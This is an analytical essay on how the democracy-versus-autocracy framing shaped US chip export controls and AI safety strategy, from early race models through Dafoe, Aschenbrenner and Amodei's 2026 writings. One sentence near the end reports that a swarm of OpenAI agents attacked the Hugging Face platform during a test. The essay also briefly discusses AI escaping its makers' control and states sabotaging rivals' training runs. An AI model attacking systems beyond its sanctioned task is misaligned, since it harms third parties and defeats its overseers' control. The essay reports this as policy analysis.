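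The administration's later controls came somewhat closer to sorting countries by political system. In October 2023 it extended the chip licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, mainly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the administration's last rule, issued in January 2025, covered the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. All eighteen foreign partners in the top tier were democracies. But India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia, so being a democracy was not enough to reach the top tier. Biden's science office still wrote that month, in the White House's *Keeping Our Pact with the American People* (2025), that nobody wanted a world driven by technology "shaped by authoritarian regimes". The Trump administration announced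 in May 2025 that it would drop the January rule.

### How the officials changed their minds

Many of the people who made these policies had served under Obama, when the aim was to trade with China. As vice president in 2011, Biden urged deeper cooperation with China and more exports of American high technology there. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two other Obama officials, wrote in 2018 that Americans had been wrong to think they could make China liberal, and they praised Trump for questioning old assumptions. Both later held senior posts on Asia under Biden.

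Bode and colleagues trace this change through official documents. In their account, a small group of officials who distrusted China gained influence under Trump, Democrats reconsidered their own views, and the pandemic raised worries about supply chains. As more people described China as a threat, other policies came to seem naive. They find no moment of decision and no master plan. They disagree with some realist scholars, who explain foreign policy by the balance of power and think the technology war was bound to happen once China grew strong enough to challenge the United States. Graham Allison, Schmidt's co-author, has argued that such a challenge will probably lead to war.

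Bode and colleagues reject realism as an explanation, but find that officials had adopted a realist story that included the contest between democracies and autocracies. The chip controls fit this reading well, since officials could defend nearly all of the rule without mentioning political systems. The summit and the internet declaration fit it less well, because neither did much to limit China's power, and a government thinking only about power would have had little reason to spend time on social scoring.

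A realist could answer that Democrats and Republicans came to the same view because they were watching the same country grow stronger. The evidence is also limited. Bode and colleagues chose their documents by searching for words such as "technology" and "China", which would miss speeches about democracy that mentioned neither. One of their main examples of the democracy plot under Biden is the final report of the NSCAI, an independent commission that did most of its work under Trump.

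Most likely, rivalry determined the administration's chip policy, while talk of democracy helped it choose and persuade partners. European governments with little wish to join a campaign for American primacy could more easily join one against surveillance and social scoring.

### Awkward partners and China's reply

The administration needed partners that did not fit a coalition of democracies. Axios' *Democracy vs. China* (2021) noted on the second day of the summit that Biden was courting Vietnam and Thailand, neither a democracy, and treating Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi as a crucial ally while saying little about his government's human rights record. All three countries joined the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which Sullivan listed in 2022 among the efforts to link "like-minded economies". In July 2022 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia to work together on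 5G networks, after spending years warning other countries against using a Chinese supplier for theirs.

There is a reasonable defence of this, but it relies only on the rivalry claim. If Vietnam buys its equipment from a company that the Chinese government can't influence, China has less power over the country, whatever kind of government Vietnam has.

Spyware was a problem within the coalition. Researchers found traces of NSO Group's Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner noticing, on phones in India, Hungary, Poland and Spain. The Israeli government had to approve its export. The FBI had bought a licence to test Pegasus but said it had never used it in an investigation. After listing NSO in 2021, the administration issued an order in March 2023 that limited the US government's own use of commercial spyware. These measures helped the administration's credibility, but they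 also confirmed that some of the most intrusive surveillance tools came from a democracy and that other democracies were among the buyers.

Chinese officials used such inconsistencies. Before the summit, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the United States was pursuing hegemony, not democracy. Pakistan, a close partner of China, declined its invitation to the summit. The State Council also published a paper claiming that China was itself a democracy when judged by its results for the people. This argument was weak, since Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out or safely campaign against it. But Biden had invited a comparison of results when he asked which system could deliver.

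Xi Jinping answered Biden when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022, five weeks after the chip controls. According to the Chinese account, he said that democracy versus authoritarianism was "not the defining feature of today's world", and he criticised the United States for starting a technology war and cutting supply chains. A month later China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization. American officials replied that the controls concerned national security and the WTO was the wrong place to discuss them.

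## AI safety researchers and the framing, 2017–2022

In October 2013, nearly four years before China published its AI plan, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released a mathematical model of an AI race. The model did not include countries or their systems of government. By 2022, some people in the small field of AI safety feared a permanent tyranny, a few wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, and others thought that talk of a race was itself dangerous. Several of them also took jobs close to American policy.

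### A race between projects

The prize in this kind of race is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead large enough to dominate the world. He thought the chance of one project gaining such a lead depended largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days, a project a few months ahead of its rivals might gain that lead, but if it took decades, rivals would have time to copy its methods.

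*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Bostrom among the writers who think that either a state or a non-state actor could take over the world in this way. Bostrom worried most that the AI would escape its makers' control and hold the advantage itself, so that no human group would win.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how competition could make such an accident more likely. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability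 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

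*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. Safety is also lower when μ is small, because a team can then gain more by taking risks than by being good at research.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the chance of disaster when teams know more. With μ set at 1, their formulas give the following results.

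| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability (%) | Each team knows its own (%) | Everyone knows everyone's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety, and so does a leading team that can see a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues summed up their advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" and recommended building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

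In this model, a team's political system can matter only by changing its rivals' enmity, meaning how much they mind losing to it. An American who believes that a Chinese victory would end democracy has an enmity close to 1. With two teams and no information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to one half, whether or not the belief is true. Safety researchers therefore had a reason to be wary of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing, whatever they thought of China.

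But accidents are the only disasters in the model, so it cannot show that the framing is wrong. If one team would use a working AI to subjugate everyone else, a reasonable person might accept a higher risk of accident to stop that team. The model also assumes the same enmity and the same temptation to cut corners for every team, though real teams differ in both.

Some safety-minded people did want particular teams to win, but they favored those teams for their caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* later gave this as one reason for speaking of a race. If someone learned how to keep powerful AI under control, companies that cared about the problem would need to finish before companies that didn't.

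A later paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled a race between states. In the model, a state that is far behind its rival, or only moderately hostile to it, waits to catch up before using a risky technology. A very hostile state that is only slightly behind uses the technology early to try to get ahead. If that state catches up, the danger falls. A narrow lead over a very hostile rival is therefore worse for the leading country than a wide one, and possibly worse than no lead. The result depends on hostility and the size of the gap, so two hostile democracies could end up in the same position.

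### Great powers and "robust totalitarianism"

States and their political systems became a regular subject of AI safety research with the work of the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He led the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group at the Future of Humanity Institute that had "almost a dozen" people when he described it in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out a research agenda for the new field. He had first drafted the agenda in July 2017, the month China released its national AI plan.

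He listed four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Great powers might go to war, because AI gave one of them a reason to strike first or made a crisis move too fast for people to manage. Developers might build AI that was not aligned with human values. Competition might force everyone to give up things they valued to keep pace. The fourth was "robust totalitarianism", in which lie detection, sensors, manipulation and autonomous weapons moved power from the public to elites and leaders.

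Dafoe described how autonomous weapons could remove a check on repression. Dictators have historically needed soldiers and officers to carry it out, and those people have sometimes refused. Writers on Chinese surveillance often missed this danger, which applies to any country with a modern army. Dafoe warned specifically that existing democracies could slide into totalitarianism or fall to a takeover. He also thought AI could help citizens, for instance by advising voters or helping people with neglected opinions find one another.

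China appears in the agenda mostly as a subject for research. Dafoe asked how much China gained, compared with other advanced countries, from its ability to direct a large economy, collect data and shut out foreign competitors. He noted that most of those other countries were liberal democracies. He also asked what the United States might do to reinforce its lead. He listed democracy, along with safety and transparency, among the values that competitors in a race are tempted to sacrifice for an advantage, but he did not argue that an American lead would save democracy.

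Dafoe reasoned that if a race is likely, and close races are the most dangerous, then the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading to others. This argument supports something like the export controls that came later, and it would also apply if a cautious autocracy were ahead of a reckless democracy. Dafoe was not certain that close races are the most dangerous. He asked whether that finding was robust and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

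Dafoe's colleague Remco Zwetsloot compiled a reading list that July to bring the existing scholarship on arms races and arms control into the field (Zwetsloot 2018). At a conference the next year, Dafoe (2019) said that competition made many of AI's political problems worse, especially security competition between great powers.

### A tyranny that never ends

The fear of permanent tyranny predates this framing and was at first discussed with little reference to AI or China. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had not lasted. Armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from within after their founding tyrants died and less committed leaders took over. People also saw from freer and richer countries that they could live differently.

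Caplan thought new technology could remove the first of these weaknesses by letting a ruler live much longer or screen successors and subjects for loyalty. A world government would remove the second, because no freer country would be left to compare it with. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. There is no good way to check this estimate. He advised resisting political centralisation and keeping many independent countries, which is hard to reconcile with hoping that any one country gains a decisive strategic advantage.

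Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, brought the idea to a wider audience in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He counted a locked-in dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would lose its chance of a good future. A small group might impose such a world by force, using technology to find and crush dissent. People might also choose it out of mistaken beliefs, or competition might lead them into it even though hardly anyone wanted it.

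Only the imposed kind of dystopia resembles the danger that American officials described, and Ord did not tie it to one country. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at about one in ten over the next century, his highest figure for any single danger, and gave no separate figure for dystopia. He thought war between great powers would make other risks worse. By his reckoning, a policy meant to prevent tyranny could therefore do more harm than good if it made war or a careless AI race more likely.

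Someone who fears any permanent tyranny needs four more assumptions to conclude that China must not win. The first is that the race will produce a winner powerful enough to decide whether such a tyranny arises. The second is that the race cannot be avoided, for example by agreement. The third is that trying to win does not raise the risk of losing control of AI by more than it reduces the risk of tyranny. The fourth is that the winning democracy stays a democracy once no rival, court or electorate can easily check the people who control the AI.

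Caplan and Dafoe gave reasons to doubt the last assumption, because the tools that would protect a regime in Beijing would also protect a small group that seized power in Washington. The assumption still has some merit, since a country with elections and independent courts probably has a better chance of restraining its leaders than one without them. But that advantage is a reason to strengthen those checks at home as well as to develop AI faster.

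### The case against race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, made the best-known early argument from this community against the language of a race. Both were at the University of Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier advised on the Armstrong model. They finished the paper in November 2017, the same month Eric Schmidt told his Washington audience that China meant to dominate AI. The paper shared the best paper award at the 2018 conference where they presented it.

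They distinguished three sources of danger. Talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it made rivals suspicious and left less room to think about how to use AI well. An actual race could reward people who cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, whoever won. Victory would also be dangerous, because it would give one group enormous power. The AI Now Institute later cited the paper for the possibility that states in a race might turn to cyberattacks or target AI researchers.

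Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's discussion of victory bears most directly on the framing. They doubted that most groups could be trusted with an overwhelming advantage, and they pointed out that a country's political direction can change quickly. The framing treats regime type as fixed, but a state that enters a ten-year race as a democracy may no longer be one when it wins.

They suggested instead presenting AI as a shared project for the global good, and stressing every country's interest in making it safe for uses such as transport and medicine. They urged researchers to help change the language, even though talk of a race can help raise money. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up the argument and blamed the race for a growing habit of dividing researchers into in-groups and out-groups.

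Researchers could adopt these alternatives more easily than defence ministries could. A ministry that thinks its rival is arming will want to know how anyone would verify a promise to cooperate, and a change of wording does not settle that. In early 2018 there was also little direct evidence that race talk changed how carefully laboratories worked, and the argument rested mainly on reasoning about incentives, as the Armstrong model did.

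Others disputed the factual claims behind the alarm. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (Foreign Affairs, November 2018), Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed *AI Superpowers*, in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States. They noted that a Google search for "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and now returned more than 50,000. Helen Toner had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

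Lee believed that researchers had already made the big breakthrough, deep learning, and that the future belonged to countries with hungry entrepreneurs and plenty of data. The reviewers answered that deep learning had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations and that more were coming, so American strength in basic research would still matter. They also doubted that data from Chinese phones would help much outside the tasks it described, since records of which news stories Chinese people read are of little use to a military planner.

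Zwetsloot and colleagues were just as doubtful about state plans. Allen and Kania, whose writing had helped spread the alarm in 2017, had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as a sign of the country's strength. But the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, less than half of what Samsung alone spent on its chip business in 2017.

The reviewers still wanted the United States to pay for research and stop the illicit transfer of technology. They objected to a return to Cold War thinking, which they feared would push armies to use accident-prone weapons too early. Their argument was about China's abilities in 2018 and would weaken as those abilities grew. They called Chinese work on surveillance "highly concerning" but did not discuss what should follow if an autocracy took the lead.

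Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, addressed that question in a September 2021 blog post about making the best of what he called the most important century. He described two ways of thinking about very powerful AI. The "competition" frame focuses on who builds it first, and people who hold it might want less authoritarian countries to invest more so that they get ahead. The "caution" frame focuses on shared dangers, such as AI that nobody controls or a hasty contest in which the most aggressive side locks in its own values. People who hold this frame favour slowing down, making agreements and researching safety.

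Karnofsky saw merit in both but expected people to give competition too much weight, because beating a villain is more exciting than avoiding a collective mistake, and speeding up a favoured country or company can make its supporters rich. He also thought people were too sure they knew which side was good. These are reasons to distrust one's own enthusiasm for the race, but they don't settle how bad a Chinese victory would be. Still, he stated unusually clearly that the framing and the safety case could conflict, and his foundation was funding research on both.

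### From Oxford to the White House

The safety world, or at least a laboratory that said safety was its purpose, had already tried to sell Washington on a race to AGI. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that from 2017 onwards Sam Altman, then co-chair of OpenAI, repeatedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to match it. When they asked how he knew, he reportedly replied, "I've heard things." Transformer and Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* both recount the magazine's report.

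One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, goes further, writing that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. The story depends on an unnamed official and on memories of meetings almost nine years earlier. If it is accurate, Altman was making the power and rivalry claims, but none of his reported words concern democracy.

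OpenAI's leaders were not consistent about rivalry either. The New Yorker also reported that a senior executive proposed a bidding war among the United States, China and Russia for the company's technology, a plan that OpenAI dropped. Page Hedley, its policy and ethics adviser, had suggested a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. In its public charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it was worried about a race that left no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and did not limit this promise to projects in particular countries.

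Altman's pitch is poor evidence that safety-minded people introduced the idea of an AI race to Washington. The officials seem not to have believed him, and OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019. The pitch does show that, as early as 2017, someone in the field thought citing a Chinese threat was the way to get the government's attention.

Open Philanthropy was much more successful at reaching officials. In January 2019 it granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, nearly twice the $30 million it had given OpenAI. Jason Matheny, CSET's founder and an NSCAI commissioner, had earlier studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. In March 2021 he joined the White House to work on technology and national security.

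CSET had no single position on the AI race. It hired Toner and Zwetsloot, who had just criticised the idea, and its 2020 study *Mainframes* warned that great powers might neglect safety if they believed they were in an arms race. But in April 2020 Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford, published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which proposed that the United States and its allies restrict exports of chip-making equipment so that China would have to keep buying advanced chips from them. In 2018 Dafoe had thanked Flynn, Karnofsky, Ord, Toner and Zwetsloot for their help with the research agenda, which indicates how few people were involved.

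Flynn and Khan's title joined the safety researchers' interest in who controls powerful AI to Washington's interest in regime type. The countries that dominated the chip supply chain were nearly all democracies, so the pair's proposal could keep military technology from a rival, deny tools to a repressive government, and give the leading countries more time to be careful. A reader could support it for any one of these reasons alone.

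This makes the link to the chip controls of October 2022 hard to interpret. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, naming Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. That is good evidence that the centre supplied staff and probably ideas. But Chhabra came from foreign policy and Buchanan from cybersecurity research, so the centre brought safety researchers together with people who had their own reasons to worry about China. Matheny left the White House in July 2022, three months before the controls appeared, to run RAND, a large policy research institute.

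The funding is even weaker evidence of what anyone believed. A foundation can choose which subjects people study without choosing their conclusions. Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the critical account of the race that reports these links. The Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China before any CSET researcher entered Biden's White House, so some form of chip control would probably have come anyway. The safety researchers may have influenced its timing and its focus on chips for training AI.

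Accounts also differ on when officials began to fear an authoritarian AGI. Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's 2017 plan, wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that a general concern about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern that China might misuse it or reach AGI first. He links this change to the October 2022 controls. Transformer also attributes Biden's policy partly to fear of AGI, but it dates senior officials' growing concern to after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the controls. The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, so the case for a hidden AGI motive depends on what officials said in private or later.

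## The framing in AI safety strategy since 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas spread among American policymakers, according to Transformer: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. AI safety strategists had discussed all three for years, mostly with little reference to China. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined them with the contest between democracy and autocracy. They thereby offered a reason, which the NSCAI had lacked, why leadership in AI might settle which political system prevails.

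### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than their makers. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays predicting AGI by 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes the case for an American victory.

Aschenbrenner began with military power. He argued that a country with superintelligence would in effect have billions of scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, and could get through decades of weapons research in a few years. His example of such a gap was the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner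 thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. He thought nuclear weapons might not protect the loser, because tiny drones and better sensors could find and disable them first.

He then argued that China could catch up despite the export controls. Chinese factories could already make chips using the same generation of technology as Nvidia's A100. In ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. American laboratories also guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or a finished model's weights.

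Aschenbrenner's argument ends with a danger that resembles the "robust totalitarianism" Dafoe had warned of in 2018. He argued that a ruler with obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detection would not have to fear a coup or revolt, and might never lose power. He concluded that the race would determine "whether freedom and democracy can survive for the next century and beyond".

Aschenbrenner made the outcome claim in full, which the NSCAI had never done outright. He hardly needed the spread claim, because a dictator who could defeat every army would not have to sell surveillance cameras abroad. His argument is more coherent than the commission's, but nearly all of it depends on the power claim, which rests on a forecast about a technology that nobody had built.

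The Gulf War supports that forecast only in part. The coalition had spent decades turning research into tanks, aircraft and trained crews, and a laboratory that designs a better drone still needs factories, minerals and electricity to produce it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raised this problem by asking how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. Aschenbrenner expected robots to build the factories, though he admitted that unknown frictions might slow this down. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Even a crushing military advantage does not automatically change the loser's political system; Saddam Hussein, for example, stayed in power for another twelve years after his defeat.

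Early critics focused on when AGI would arrive. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, thought the prediction that it was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection is now much weaker because, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies by June 2026.

Aschenbrenner gave an unusual reason for preferring democracy. He wrote that he did not know which values were right and trusted democracies because they experiment and correct their mistakes. This reasoning also supports preventing any single government from holding power that no one can challenge. He acknowledged that whoever had superintelligence would feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, but he offered little protection against this beyond the hope that Americans would follow the wisdom of the country's founders.

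### Amodei's entente

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a mostly hopeful essay about what "powerful AI", his preferred term for AGI, could do for health and prosperity. He was less hopeful about politics and saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict and autocrats benefit from better propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that democracies would need the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

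Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND. It has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, develops AI quickly, and keeps chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries.
2. It uses the resulting lead, even a temporary one, to achieve military superiority.
3. It shares the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy.
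4. As more countries join, its worst adversaries become isolated and eventually find it better to stop competing and take the same offer.

Most of this, including the chip controls and the help for other countries, comes from the NSCAI's plan for a coalition. Amodei added the expectation that powerful AI would give the coalition enough strength to make its rivals give up.

| | NSCAI, 2021 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Amodei, 2024 |
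|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Systems that existed or were close | Superintelligence | "Powerful AI" |
| What the lead brings | Economic and military gains over years | Power to defeat any rival | Military superiority and bargaining power |
| How long it might last | Not worked out | Permanently, if a dictator wins | Possibly a "durable advantage" |
| Offer to autocracies | Talks on crises and nuclear weapons | Noninterference and shared benefits, for accepting safety rules | Shared benefits, if they stop competing |

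Some of the same people were involved, and these ideas clearly circulated within a small group. Jason Matheny, a former NSCAI commissioner, was running RAND when it prepared the entente paper. Amodei later thanked him and Richard Fontaine, who had helped devise the T-12, for commenting on a draft of his June 2026 essay, though people who comment on a draft may disagree with it. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on Biden's chip controls, joined Anthropic.

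Transformer describes the entente as an offer to autocracies to become liberal democracies or face a superior army. Amodei's terms were looser, since he asked adversaries only to stop competing. But he also hoped dissidents would organise with the help of AI services that dictators could not block, so Beijing would be accepting a means of its own overthrow. Aschenbrenner's bargain would be easier to accept, because the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs once it was clear that the United States would win.

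The precedents Amodei cited had mixed results. He compared the sharing of benefits to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s programme through which the United States spread civilian nuclear technology and later supplied Iran's first research reactor. He also hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell. That advantage did not keep Russia democratic or make China democratic. To succeed, his proposed entente would have to give democracies far more influence than they had then.

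### How a lead is supposed to buy time

Safety researchers had long warned that competition makes developers careless, yet some people who shared this worry wanted to win the AI race. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei said the two positions were compatible. He argued that if the United States and China were level at every stage, the economic and military rewards would give both a rational reason to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger, whereas a side with a clear lead could slow down without being overtaken.

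Aschenbrenner thought developers might have to pause for six months, in the middle of very rapid progress, to make sure they could control their systems. A country with a two-year lead would still be about 18 months ahead after such a pause, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described the lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

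A lead over China does provide extra time, but the leader has to choose to use it. An American company two years ahead of China may be only two months ahead of another American company, which gives it a reason to hurry that is unrelated to China. Amodei recognised this and wanted common rules for companies within democracies. A theft could also erase the lead overnight, so Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security at the laboratories. A rival that sees itself falling permanently behind may also attack, and Aschenbrenner expected a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing centres before it was too late.

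The lead must also be long enough for alignment work to reduce the danger. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and proposed policies that might extend that lead to 12 to 24 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

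Chip controls and domestic rules might provide enough time if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, no realistic lead is enough and safety depends on an agreement with China. Which of them is right depends on how hard it is to control AI, not on a country's political system.

### One contest, several policies

During 2025, companies with very different interests spoke of the same contest. In January, Amodei (2025) wrote in The Wall Street Journal, with the former White House official Matt Pottinger, that the incoming Trump administration could secure a historic advantage for "the U.S. and the free world". The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that America "must win the AI war". After an international summit in February, Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* statement listed the need for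 democracies to keep the lead as one of the topics that deserved more attention.

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the coming AI action plan. It said Trump's policies could ensure that AI "built on democratic principles" prevailed over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's 2018 charter had not distinguished between countries in this way. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the submission and found one in every policy proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Competition with China might be a reason to build power lines quickly, but it is a much weaker reason to let companies train on books without paying the authors, unless payment would slow American laboratories enough for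 them to lose their lead.

Others cited the contest to oppose safety rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion about regulation, and also disagreed with the chip industry about exports. Nvidia said America wins by sharing its technology, and David Sacks, the White House adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again. In December Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap.

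Much of this disagreement is about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. If he is right, AI is a market in which America gains by having the most customers. But if a short lead in AGI could be decisive, selling chips to the nearest rival is reckless. Both sides could say they were defending democracy against the Chinese Communist Party, so the framing gave the government no basis for choosing between their policies.

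In *Superintelligence Strategy*, also from March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted that superintelligence could bring decisive power but doubted that anyone could safely race for it. They were responding to proposals for an American "Manhattan Project", which the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended in November 2024. They argued that a state that feared permanent defeat would sabotage its rival first, perhaps by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing a data centre. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and models from terrorists, and to build more chips and drones at home.

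*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The argument was notable coming from Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, who had recently taken out a newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the AI war. Regime type matters little to the argument, since two hostile democracies could deter each other in the same way. But deterrence requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got and what will provoke an attack. Software is easier to hide than missiles, and a government that misjudges its rival's progress might strike too early or too late.

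### Anthropic's position in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave more attention to what a winning democracy might do with its power than Aschenbrenner or the NSCAI had. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that were competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He argued that a drone army that a handful of people could operate would threaten citizens anywhere. He proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely illegitimate.

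He also feared a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to design the next and the leader keeps pulling away. This was his main reason for thinking a lead could last. Yet in *2028* Anthropic objected to calling the competition a race, because the word suggests a finish line where one side wins. The company expected a continuing contest in which China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. That is close to Ding's view that adoption matters more than invention, although Anthropic still considered model quality most important.

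Some claims in *2028* went beyond the evidence. Anthropic wrote that Chinese exports had enabled autocrats abroad to stifle dissent more effectively, but the best study of the trade had found only that purchases coincided with declining democratic institutions. The paper was more specific about chips, citing an analysis that forecast Huawei would produce computing power equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

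By June, Amodei was describing a less demanding coalition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that members would keep full authority over their own affairs, and that countries that were not natural allies could join if they met its standards, which included rejecting AI-powered repression. He still expected AI to give countries enormous power, and compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

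His view of slowing down changed more. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI was now speeding up AI development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with China.

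Amodei kept the chip controls. The Communist Party newspaper Global Times quoted his prediction that his measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation to enact the slowdown but still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

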